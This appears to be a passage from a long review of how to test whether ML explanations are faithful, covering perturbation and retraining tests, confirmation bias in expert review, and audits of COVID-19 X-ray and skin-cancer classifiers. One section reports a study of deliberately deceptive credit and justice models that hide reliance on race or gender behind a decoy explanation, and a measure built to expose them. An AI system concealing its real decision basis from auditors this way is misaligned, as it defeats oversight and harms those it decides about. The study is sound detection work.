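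ROAD's averaging of neighbours relies on adjacent pixels usually being alike, so it doesn't carry over to a loan table, whose columns have no neighbours. The removal orders also still disagree somewhat, although Rong and colleagues point out that they may measure different qualities, in which case perfect agreement would be the wrong goal. Even when tests agree, their results can be biased in the same way. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, a 2021 paper that used ROAR, found that smoothing an attribution map was enough to bring its result level with the best methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind in both ROAR and ROAD, probably because a network can infer scattered missing pixels from the ones around them but can't do so for a solid region.

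### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues change how the model is trained, so that the model under test is also the model in use. They add a second copy of each training text with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also made the method of removing words hardly matter, whereas with ordinary models it had mattered a good deal. In those models, hiding words from the network's attention or replacing them with a mask symbol worked best, and setting them to zero was up to 10 points worse.

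Training on masked text also changed the scores for explanations. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the explanation method Anchors had a better sufficiency score than LIME for the ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better), but a worse one for the models trained on masked text (31.0 against 27.1). Comprehensiveness was often much lower after masked training. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to push an ordinary model's score to an extreme with inputs unlike those it was trained on. Masked training may also teach a model to use whatever evidence remains, so that any single group of words matters less. In that case, the training changes what the model relies on as well as how well the test measures it.

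*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports that a similar method caused no loss of performance on 16 datasets, and that a statistical test confirmed masked texts were no longer off-distribution. A developer can therefore train a model this way with little loss of performance, but an outside auditor usually has to test the model as it is. Hase and colleagues also don't claim that masked training entirely removes the influence of the random seed.

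*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) leaves the original model unchanged and fine-tunes a copy on inputs with random parts missing. The masks don't depend on any explanation, so they can't leak the class as ROAR's do, and the same copy can be used to test every explanation method. The test then removes a random portion of the top features, but never more of the input than was removed in fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning removed up to 100 of 1,000 features. If an explanation selects 400 and the test would normally remove half of them, it removes 100 instead of 200.

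Zheng and colleagues checked whether the test ranks explanations correctly by mixing increasing amounts of noise into attribution maps, assuming that noisier maps are worse. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ordering and the correct one when the test removes important pixels. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means that the test tended to rank noisier maps higher.

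| Maps and images | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial random removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GradCAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GradCAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Removing fewer pixels at a time seems to account for most of the improvement, since it gives a perfect ranking in three of the four rows without any fine-tuning. In the remaining row, fine-tuning improves the ranking but doesn't make it perfect. The table also makes the problem look broader than it is. When the tests removed the least important pixels instead, all four ranked the maps correctly, and on a sentiment classifier plain removal already gave a perfect ranking in both directions.

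Telling a map from a noisier version of itself is fairly easy, and success at it doesn't show that F-Fidelity can rank two different methods. The fine-tuned copy is also a different model from the original, though it is closer to the original than ROAR's retrained model is. Hase and colleagues had already objected to evaluating explanations with a specially trained model, because the result may not hold for the model that makes the decisions.

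### Regenerating a realistic input

Another approach is to rebuild the input without the feature, so that the altered version looks like real data. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, did this for models that scan security footage for unusual events. For each video, their system predicts a graph of the people and things present, their actions and the outcomes, such as police officers, an arrest and a restraint. A generator then rebuilds the video's features (the numbers the detector reads, not the picture) from the graph and a noisy copy of those features. It does this once with the whole graph and once with part of it masked, and the auditor compares the detector's AUC on the two versions. Because both versions are rebuilt, any damage from rebuilding has little effect on the comparison. That damage was at most 0.30 points on the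 main set of footage.

Masking every chain that led to an outcome lowered the performance of six detectors by 4.23 to 6.78 points. As a matched control, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev masked the same number of randomly chosen items, and the effect ranged from a loss of 1.13 points to a gain of 1.45. The typical random deletion moved the rebuilt features further from the full version than masking the outcomes did, so the size of the change in the features can't explain the difference in performance.

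They also trained a second generator with the added goal of making videos without outcomes come out different from complete ones. This generator failed the control, because masking the outcomes did clearly more damage than random deletion for only one of the six detectors, and clearly less for two. One detector lost 42.48 points to random deletion and none to masking. Without the control, an auditor could easily have reported the result for the detector that masking damaged more as a finding about what that detector relies on.

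Even the successful version partly has this problem. The component that encodes the graph learned to place graphs without outcomes far from complete ones. When D'Amicantonio and Bondarev removed that part of its training, both kinds of deletion had similarly small effects. They think this training makes the intervention precise. A sceptic could say that it creates the contrast between the two kinds of deletion, and the random deletions are a good but partial answer to that objection. The same training placed graphs without background items close to complete ones, so, as they acknowledge, the finding that deleting background items has almost no effect is not evidence about the detectors.

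The graph is another weak point, because the system learned to draw graphs from a vision-language model, and three such models drew quite different connections for the same video. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was between 0.14 and 0.25, while graphs of two different videos of the same kind of event scored between 0.11 and 0.17. "The outcome" is therefore partly one model's reading of the scene. The published figures describe detectors over a whole dataset, so they can't verify the explanation of a single alarm.

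### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026, turns the off-distribution objection into part of the definition of faithfulness. Under this definition, an attribution is faithful only for a stated set of changes and a stated tolerance ξ, and it has to meet two conditions. The first is agreement, which means that the attribution predicts the effect of each change to within the tolerance:

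$$|\Delta\ell-\hat{\Delta}\ell|\le\xi$$

Here Δℓ is the observed change in the model's output, and the version with a hat is the change the attribution implies. The second condition, validity, is that the model's training must have included changes of this kind or explicitly prepared the model for them. For masking, this means the model saw masked contexts during training.

The lender's postcode flag meets the second condition if the training data include similar applicants without the flag. If its Shapley value of 0.10 is read as the effect of removing the flag, it fails on agreement for any tolerance below 0.10, because removing the flag lowers the score by 0.20. The 20-year-old with 30 years of employment fails on validity, so whether the attribution predicts the score correctly doesn't matter. The paper sorts families of methods by the same conditions. Gradients tend to fail on agreement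 because they describe tiny changes, and people usually want to know about large ones. SHAP and similar methods fail on validity when they replace words with zeros or random tokens.

The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing text in which a random share of the words, from none to all, is masked. A masked word is therefore a familiar input, which is a real improvement on inserting a symbol the model has never seen. But the model has also learned to infer missing words from context, so masking "dreadful" in a hostile review may have little effect on its output. Random masking in training also seldom removes only the most informative words, as a test of an explanation does. A test that is valid in the paper's sense gives a meaningful result, but an auditor still has to interpret it.

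### Checking against real cases only

A developer can also build a model that behaves one way on real cases and another way on the artificial inputs that explanation methods and perturbation tests rely on. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure, AXE, that uses only real cases. AXE takes an explanation's top n features and finds the cases nearest to the original case on those features alone. It then checks whether the model's predictions for these neighbours match its prediction for the original case, and the score is the share of cases in which they do. For example, if an explanation says that a missed payment decided the outcome, the model should mostly give the same decision to other people who missed a payment.

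Rawal and colleagues tested AXE in ten settings with deceptive models of this kind, using credit and criminal justice data. The models' outputs depended on a protected characteristic, race or gender, while explanation software pointed to a harmless decoy. AXE scored the true explanation above the decoy in all ten settings. A measure that perturbs the top features failed in three, and one that perturbs the unimportant features failed in seven. For one credit model, perturbing the protected characteristic moved the output by 0.032 and perturbing the decoy moved it by 0.148, so the decoy looked more important. AXE scored the protected characteristic 1.00 and the decoy 0.68.

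These conditions favoured AXE because a single feature determined each decision and the researchers wrote the competing explanations themselves. AXE measures how well a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. In Janzing and colleagues' example, where two inputs are always equal and the model uses only the first, AXE would give both a perfect score. It can expose a decoy that has little to do with the decisions, but it can't distinguish the postcode flag from another column that closely tracks it. It also ignores the sign of the attributions and uses their size only to choose the top n features.

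### What a pass or a failure supports

Suppose changing the top features moves the score in the direction the explanation implies, and clearly more than a matched control does. If the altered inputs resemble real ones, this is good evidence that the model depends on those features for cases like the ones tested. It isn't evidence that the remaining features don't matter, and it's evidence that the attributions are the right size only if the auditor compared the sizes. If the result holds with a flat grey patch but disappears with a realistic filling, it supports only a claim about how the model reacts to grey patches. Auditors should therefore repeat the test with a second kind of replacement. With tabular data, they can also count the real cases that resemble each altered one, which would be zero for the 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

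If changing the top features hardly moves the score, the explanation may have named features that the model ignores, other features may carry the same information, or the replacement may have restored what the auditor removed. Averaging the neighbouring pixels can restore much of a small mark, and a generator asked to redraw a scan without a tumour may draw the tumour again. If the test involved retraining, the new model may have learned to use different features. Before blaming the explanation, the auditor can run the same test on a model trained to rely on a known feature, such as a planted hospital tag. If the test doesn't detect that reliance, its result on the original model can't count against the explanation.

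If the control lowers the score almost as much as changing the top features does, the test is inconclusive. The auditor needs to try a gentler or more realistic change before judging the explanation.

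## How confirmation bias enters both checks

When a test gives an unwelcome result, the auditor has to decide whether to blame the explanation, the model or the test. People tend to settle such questions in favour of what they already believe. In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) defines this tendency as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour one's existing beliefs, expectations or a "hypothesis in hand". The term covers only bias that people don't notice in themselves, so it excludes a lawyer who deliberately builds a one-sided case. A company reviewing its own model has a motive to approve it, but an outside radiologist with no stake in the result can also be biased.

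Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. The students had to find the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers and hearing whether each set fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. The most common wrong guess was that the numbers go up by two, and someone who tests that guess with sets such as 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" every time. Only six students got the rule right at their first attempt. They had tried 8.0 sets on average before answering, compared with 3.7 for the 22 students who first announced a wrong rule.

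The successful students also tried different kinds of sets. Their ratio of sets that broke their current idea to sets that fitted it averaged 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the others. To refute "goes up by two", a student has to propose a set that breaks that rule and still gets a "yes", such as 1, 2, 10. A set such as 6, 4, 2 doesn't help, because it breaks the true rule as well. The equivalent in a perturbation test is to change a feature that the explanation leaves out and find that the score changes.

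Nickerson reports a 1962 objection that a student might propose 3, 5, 7 to rule out "even numbers" rather than to confirm "goes up by two". Testing cases that one expects to succeed is therefore biased only if one never tries a case that could prove the idea wrong.

### Automation bias and justified prior knowledge

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output because a computer produced it. A reviewer who approves a plausible explanation could be showing automation bias or confirmation bias. If the explanation contradicts what the reviewer believes, automation bias makes them more likely to accept it, whereas confirmation bias makes them more likely to reject it.

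Studies don't always separate the two. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias as the share of cases in which people agreed with the AI, whether or not it was right. That share was 58.9 per cent without explanations and 56.6 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The measure also includes cases where the person would have reached the same answer alone.

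*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) covers only cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first choice. People who had used AI before switched to a wrong suggestion 32.3 per cent of the time and to a correct one 47.1 per cent of the time. For people who had not, the figures were 40.2 and 51.0 per cent. Neither stubbornness nor deference alone would explain these results.

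A radiologist who knows that a hospital's tag has nothing to do with arthritis should use that knowledge when judging a model. Using prior knowledge this way isn't a bias. Confirmation bias begins when a belief changes how much weight the radiologist gives the evidence itself.

### What a pass is worth

Let p be the auditor's belief, before a check, that an explanation is faithful. Let a be the proportion of faithful explanations that pass the check, and b the proportion of unfaithful ones that pass. After a pass, the belief should be

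$$P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}$$

Here are two checks with illustrative percentages, starting from a belief of 50 per cent:

| Check | Faithful ones that pass | Unfaithful ones that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert approval | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Perturbation test | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |

How strongly a pass supports an explanation depends on the ratio of a, the pass rate for faithful explanations, to b, the pass rate for unfaithful ones. This ratio is 1.125 for expert approval and 4.5 for the perturbation test. Nickerson describes evidence that people often consider only how likely an observation is if their belief is true. A reviewer who does this is reassured that experts approve 90 per cent of faithful explanations and doesn't ask what share of unfaithful ones they approve.

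A reviewer with good reason to think an explanation unlikely might start with a 5 per cent belief that it is right. Passing the same perturbation test should raise that belief to only 19 per cent. Two reviewers with different starting beliefs can therefore reasonably disagree after seeing the same result. But a reviewer who calls the test decisive when the result is expected and unreliable when it isn't is biased, because a and b don't depend on what the reviewer hoped to find.

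### Where the bias gets in

Confirmation bias enters most directly when reviewers assume that an explanation is faithful to the model because it agrees with their expectations. Nickerson cites a 1949 study in which people readily accepted a personality sketch as an accurate description of themselves and seldom considered how well it would describe others. Similarly, a saliency map that marks the middle of a photograph will look right for almost anything the photographer put there.

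Expectations also affect the patterns people see across many cases. In experiments from the 1960s, Chapman and Chapman showed people drawings paired with statements about the personality of whoever drew them. The drawings and statements were unrelated by design, but people saw the connections they expected. A clinician who leafs through 50 maps could likewise get the impression that the model usually relies on the tumour, so it's safer to count the maps that highlight it.

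Auditors can also go wrong by investigating only the surprises. In the table above, a failed review is more informative than a pass, so there is some reason to look harder at mismatches. But suppose that an auditor accepts any pass and, after a failure, blames the test, changes the replacement and tries again, up to three times. If the attempts are independent, an unfaithful explanation now passes with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, and a faithful one almost always does. A pass raises the belief from 50 to 67 per cent instead of 82. With five attempts it reaches only 60. (Repeated tests of one explanation are seldom fully independent, so the real loss would usually be smaller.)

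An auditor can rerun a perturbation test in many ways. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, notes that results depend on how finely the tester divides the image, what replaces the removed parts, and whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the correct one. Two options for each would make eight versions of the test. Any one rerun may be justified, but an auditor who reruns failed tests should also rerun passed ones.

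Experts can also usually find an explanation for an odd feature. The doctors who explained why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients were probably right, but they would also have had an explanation if the model had shown asthma raising the risk. When experts could have explained either result, their explanation is weak evidence until it predicts something else that someone can check, such as whether patients with asthma reached intensive care sooner.

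In a perturbation test, the simplest mistake is to stop too early. Suppose the explanation for the lender's applicant attributes 0.35 to the missed payment, 0.25 to high card use and nothing to the postcode. The auditor finds that resetting either the missed payment or card use lowers the score by 0.30. Both changes are in the expected direction and close to the expected size, so the auditor approves the explanation. A third run, with the postcode flag removed, would have lowered the score by 0.20, although the explanation implies no change.

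### Experts and plausible maps

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experts trust a model because its explanation is faithful or because it is plausible. Twenty-two doctors and 22 computer science students judged hypothetical models that told two lung conditions apart on X-rays. Each model came with a map that marked either the relevant part of the lung or an irrelevant area, and with a faithfulness score that was either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. Participants rated each model from −2 for "reject" to 2 for "recommend".

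| Average difference in rating, X-rays | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible map minus implausible map, high faithfulness score | 1.81 | 0.23 |
| Plausible map minus implausible map, low faithfulness score | 1.11 | 0 |
| High score minus low score, plausible map | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| High score minus low score, implausible map | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Han and colleagues conclude that experts follow plausibility. The 1.81 is reasonable, though, because a faithful map that marks the wrong part of the lung shows that the model is relying on the wrong area, and a doctor should reject it. The 1.11 is clearer evidence of bias. A map with a faithfulness score near zero gives almost no information about the model, so what it marks shouldn't matter.

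The paper sets its significance threshold at 0.05 divided by 36 tests and gives the result as 0.0001, but the correct result is 0.0014. The printed figure must be a slip, because the paper marks p-values as high as 0.00077 as significant. The error matters because the 1.11 has a p-value of about 0.00025, which passes the correct threshold but not the printed one. The doctors' 0.82 has a p-value of 0.0026, which narrowly misses even the correct threshold, so the doctors may have paid some attention to the faithfulness score.

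In two butterfly tasks in the same experiment, Han and colleagues made some participants experts by teaching them to tell the types apart. These new experts followed plausibility much as the doctors had, which suggests that knowing the right answer is enough to cause this and that medical training isn't the reason. The paper's other claim, that laypeople follow faithfulness, is weak because only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant, and it came from doctors judging butterflies.

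The maps and scores were invented, and participants had just learned what the score meant. One doctor wrote that the heat map was "more important than any F value stats", which could reflect bias or a reasonable distrust of an unfamiliar score.

### Counsellors in job centres

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, studied counsellors at work in a European employment agency. The counsellors used a model that rated each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. They could keep or override the rating, then scored their confidence from 1 to 5. In three of the six job centres, the counsellors also saw the six features, out of 95, that SHAP ranked as most influential.

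The researchers used the counsellors' final ratings to infer which features they considered important. They then compared cases where at least four of these features were among the model's top six with cases where none were. The difference in confidence between the two kinds of case was 0.28 points larger in centres that showed the explanations. This increase fell to 0.08 when the comparison group also included cases with one match, and to 0.03 when it included cases with up to two.

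This is the most direct evidence that matching reasons make professionals more confident, but it has several weaknesses. The counsellors gave their ratings after seeing the model's, so their inferred beliefs partly reflect the model. The researchers randomised six job centres but calculated significance as if they had randomised individual cases. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test based on the centres could not give a p-value below 0.05. The extra confidence would be justified if the predictions were right more often when the reasons matched, but the study did not compare outcomes.

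*What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of spoken AI advice on medical symptoms, describes a similar effect in earlier experiments with numerical estimates. Advice close to a person's own estimate makes them more confident even when it barely changes the estimate, but the effect fades as the advice moves further away.

### Believing wrong predictions

For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 950 people online across 19 studies. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The table covers four methods on photographs of birds. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to patches from the training images. The last column applies the formula above to each method, starting from a 50 per cent belief that the prediction is correct.

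| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Belief after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 52% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 57% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 58% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 51% |

These figures are about as uninformative as the invented 90 and 80 per cent, although they were measured. But they concern whether a prediction is correct, not whether its explanation is faithful. Kim and colleagues call the result confirmation bias, and it fits the broad definition because the prediction gives people a "hypothesis in hand". However, they chose birds because most participants would know little about them, and they hid the species names, so few people had a belief of their own to confirm. Automation bias explains the result equally well. The task also had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so we can't tell whether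 the explanations increased belief.

Beliefs can change which explanation method appears best. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) asked 123 crowd workers to predict how a model would answer questions about a short text. One model usually gave sensible answers, while another followed a silly rule, choosing the first place in the text where the question's last word appeared. Without explanations, people predicted 45 per cent of the sensible model's answers but only 16 per cent of the silly one's. Integrated gradients helped most with the sensible model (84 per cent, against 79 for plain gradients), while plain gradients helped most with the silly one (69 per cent, against 58 for integrated gradients).

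In a second experiment, 48 people looked at explanations from two models and chose the better model. When the alternative was the silly model, they were right 95 per cent of the time with integrated gradients and 89 per cent with plain gradients. When the alternative was a weaker but sensible model, they were right 85 per cent of the time with plain gradients but only 52 per cent with integrated gradients, where guessing would give 50. Testing only with the silly model would not have revealed this drop. González and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients may still be the more faithful method, since people often complained that it highlighted irrelevant words, and a faithful explanation can contain such words.

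*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) reports a study of 136 participants in which those who trusted the AI more and liked its explanations more were worse at judging its answers. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people compare a saliency map with their own sense of what is relevant, and call this "explanation confirmation bias". However, the researchers had made half of the AI's answers wrong, so distrust was a good strategy in this study but could lower performance with a more accurate AI.

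### Confidence without better decisions

In a 2026 study of financial and medical risk models, including one for card fraud, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. Participants saw the model's score and, in most conditions, the four largest attributions from one of eight versions of Shapley values. A control condition had no explanations. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49 to 58 per cent, but none reliably improved accuracy.

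The paper describes this as a risk of automation bias. Its abstract overstates the result by saying that explanations "consistently" increased confidence. One version increased it by only 2 per cent, and several others had small, uncertain effects. The estimates for accuracy are too imprecise to rule out modest gains or losses. Nobody recorded what the participants believed about each case before they saw the explanation, so the study can't separate confirmation bias from other causes of confidence.

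Other recent experiments have had mixed results. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people judging news articles became more confident after reading AI explanations, even when the AI's label was wrong. But their political leanings had little effect on their decisions, which suggests they were not mainly defending prior beliefs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no effect of the type of explanation on confidence or trust when people assessed factual claims. Some participants said that comparing the explanation with the evidence helped them spot the AI's errors.

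*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested for confirmation bias. Some participants received explanations whose parts conflicted, which would let a biased reader pick the part that suited them. The researchers expected these participants to revise their decisions less often and to be more confident in their original choice. They found no strong evidence of this, because participants in every condition tended to keep their first decision.

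Confirmation bias is well established in psychology, but how strongly it affects reviews of explanations is still uncertain. The doctors' ratings and the counsellors' confidence are the best evidence that it affects them, though the numbers that matter in both studies are small (22 doctors and six job centres).

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, list ways of reducing bias that researchers developed mainly for doctors and courts, such as group decisions, personal accountability and deliberate pauses. They warn that these methods still need testing in machine learning. The remedies below largely need the same testing, because the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

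Reviewers can write down which features they expect, and in which direction, before they see any attributions, so that they can't later decide they had expected an odd feature all along. But a written record isn't enough by itself. Wason's students wrote a reason beside every set of numbers, yet in 18 of the 22 cases where a student's first announced rule was wrong, the rule included the reason given for the first set. Reviewers should therefore also record which result would count against the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires more generally that a check be able to refute an explanation as well as support it.

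Recording a view may also make people cling to it. Nickerson concludes from the evidence that people who have taken a position go on to defend it. To avoid this, one person can record the expectations and another can score the results. Asking directly for objections may also help. In one study Nickerson cites, people could give reasons against their own view when asked, although they hadn't volunteered any.

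Blinding hides information that could lead reviewers to favour one result. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated 60 maps each, in random order and without knowing which of three models had produced them. This keeps raters from favouring a particular model, but they can still prefer maps that look right. Hiding the object's name may reduce that preference a little. When Kim and colleagues showed people the true labels of everyday photographs, people became slightly worse at picking out the correct prediction. Kim and colleagues suggest that the labels drew people towards heatmaps that outlined the named object. In a perturbation test, whoever decides whether a run was faulty shouldn't know if it changed the top features or the matched control.

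Auditors can also mix known false explanations into the review, such as maps from a randomised network or from a different image. This measures b, the rate at which reviewers approve unfaithful explanations. If they approve 40 out of 50 planted maps, the rate is 80 per cent, plus or minus about 11 points. The planted maps have to resemble the mistakes real methods make, because reviewers will easily reject crude fakes and look more discerning than they are. To measure a, the auditor also needs faithful explanations, for example from a simple model whose formula is known.

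Adding more raters helps only if they make different mistakes. With the illustrative figures above, approval by five experts whose errors are independent raises a 50 per cent belief to 64 per cent. If all five expect the same features for the same reasons, their approval raises it to little more than the 53 per cent that one expert's approval would give. A radiologist and the technician who runs the scanner may be a better pair than two radiologists, since the technician knows where the tags come from.

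AI raters have the same weakness. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images. In object-location tasks, the models rejected 73.0 per cent of wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only 57.5 per cent when the answers came with a plausible explanation.

Finally, auditors should change features that nobody expected to matter. This takes little effort with tabular data. The job-centre model had 95 features and the counsellors saw six, so resetting each of the others takes 89 more runs per case. With images, the auditor can change randomly chosen regions outside the map. Wason's successful students did something like this, but by choice, so the experiment doesn't prove that instructing people to do it would work. Resetting features one at a time will also miss pairs that carry the same information.

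### Why experts should keep using what they know

To remove prior beliefs from the review, González and colleagues suggest testing explanations on fictitious subjects, about which nobody has any beliefs. This is a sensible way to compare explanation methods, but a hospital can't use it to decide whether its own model should be using a tag in the corner of an X-ray.

Expectations are also useful more often than the word "bias" suggests. Kliegr and colleagues note that many mental shortcuts work well in ordinary conditions and fail only in unfamiliar ones. A doctor's sense that a feature is wrong comes from experience with patients and is usually worth following up. It is a less reliable guide to what a neural network has computed, because experience with patients doesn't cover that.

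Han and colleagues argue that people should establish that an explanation is faithful before they interpret it. Experts can then use their knowledge to judge the model, which is what they are qualified to do. They can still help before the perturbation test by listing suspicious features and pointing out impossible inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. If the auditor also wants to treat their approval of an explanation as evidence that it is faithful, the auditor should first find out how often they approve unfaithful ones.

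## Two medical audits that joined expert review to perturbation

Researchers at the University of Washington audited medical image classifiers by working out which features the models seemed to use, then altering some of them to see whether the predictions changed. Their first audit covered models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and their second covered models that detect skin cancer. In both audits, they found models relying on features that were probably irrelevant to the disease.

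### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020 several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the training data made the task too easy. Many groups had taken their COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and their COVID-negative X-rays from another, so a model could separate the two classes by learning any consistent difference between the collections instead of signs of the disease.

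They trained their own models in the same way on two datasets. The first combined 408 X-rays from scientific papers and websites, most of them of COVID-19 patients, with 112,120 from one US hospital. The second had 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays and 96,270 others, all from one region of Spain, which should have left fewer differences to exploit. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a dissertation that includes a later version of the audit, gives these AUCs:

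| Training data | New X-rays from the same dataset | X-rays from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Second dataset | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so the first model lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second about 60 per cent.

A fall like this doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. X-rays in scientific papers may show unusually clear cases, for example, while many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but no visible signs of the disease. The researchers therefore retrained the second model, counting a patient as positive only if a radiologist had also noted possible signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, with AUCs of 0.973 and 0.74, and it also appeared with nine other network designs.

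To find out what the models were using, the researchers computed saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case real X-rays from patients without COVID-19. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope. Many also highlighted the laterality marker, a letter that labels the patient's left or right side, and others highlighted the corners of the image or the diaphragm. The researchers compared the maps with a published account of where radiologists look for COVID-19, which is a less formal review than having several radiologists judge the maps separately.

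Other groups had checked similar models with saliency maps and found nothing wrong, but DeGrave points out that they reported only one to three maps each. If a third of a model's maps highlighted the marker, three randomly chosen maps would all miss it 30 per cent of the time. For this audit, the researchers sorted 100 random maps from each dataset by whether they highlighted a marker.

### Swapping the markers

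The maps suggested that the markers mattered, so the researchers tested this by swapping the markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and another X-ray. If the model used the markers, the score of the COVID-19 X-ray should fall and the score of the other should rise. As a control, they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. They also tested the effect of shoulder position by copying the shoulders of a patient without COVID-19 to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in the COVID-19 X-rays.

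The scores below are log odds, where 0 means a 50 per cent chance of COVID-19:

| Change | Before | After | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-ray gets the other marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Other X-ray gets the COVID-19 marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 4 of 1,000 |

The last column follows from the p-values that DeGrave and colleagues report, which they calculated as

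$$p=\frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

Here n is the number of random patches and r is the number that moved the score further in the expected direction than the targeted change did. With r = 4 and n = 1,000, p is 0.005.

A letter in the image raised the second X-ray's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50 per cent. But the first X-ray's probability only fell from 99.995 to 98.8 per cent, so the model still had plenty of other evidence for COVID-19, medical or not. The swaps show that the model used the markers, but the markers may not have decided its diagnoses.

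The shoulder test also shows why it helps to compare maps from both classes. The researchers thought to move the shoulders because maps of COVID-19 X-rays often highlighted shoulders at the top edge, while maps of the other X-rays did not. The map for the X-ray they altered highlighted the shoulders only after the move.

One pair of X-rays could be unusual, so the researchers repeated each test on 20 randomly chosen images. In all 20, swapping the marker changed the score more than the average random patch did, and so did moving the shoulders. The control for the shoulders may have been weaker than in the first test, where the random patches went to the same top corners. According to one description in the dissertation, the patches in the larger test went to random positions. If so, the larger test can't rule out that pasting almost anything into those corners would raise the score.

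### When removing a shortcut doesn't help

The researchers also cut off the markers by cropping every X-ray to its central 75 per cent, then retrained the models. Performance on outside data did not improve, as it should have if the markers were the main problem. DeGrave suggests that the models switched to other shortcuts, such as the size of the lungs relative to the image. Like ROAR, this test involved retraining, so it showed whether a new model could learn something better without the markers, whereas the swaps tested what the existing model used.

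Better data helped more. A third dataset took both classes from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as the second dataset, but a model trained on it reached an AUC of 0.80 on the outside X-rays, compared with 0.70. Its AUC on its own test images was 0.79, so it no longer did worse on outside X-rays.

Even a small gap doesn't prove that a model is sound, because a shortcut can work at several hospitals. In both original datasets, for example, men made up a larger share of the COVID-19 patients than of the others. The researchers trained the same kind of network to predict a patient's sex, or the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and it achieved an AUC of at least 0.94 on outside data. They conclude that only a minority of the COVID-19 models' performance came from real signs of disease. That is plausible, but they didn't measure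 it directly, and a network that can learn to recognise a patient's sex doesn't necessarily use it to detect COVID-19.

### Counterfactual images of skin lesions

Saliency maps worked on the X-rays because a marker has a definite place in the image. They are less useful for skin cancer, where the colour of a mole, the pattern of its pigment and its texture all occupy the same pixels. A map that highlights the mole doesn't show which of these affected the model's prediction.

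In their second audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactual images instead. They generated two altered versions of a lesion photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Dermatologists then described how the two versions differed.

They audited five classifiers that can tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it:

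- DeepDerm is a reproduction of a well-known academic model.
- ModelDerm 2018 is an earlier version of a product approved for use in Europe.
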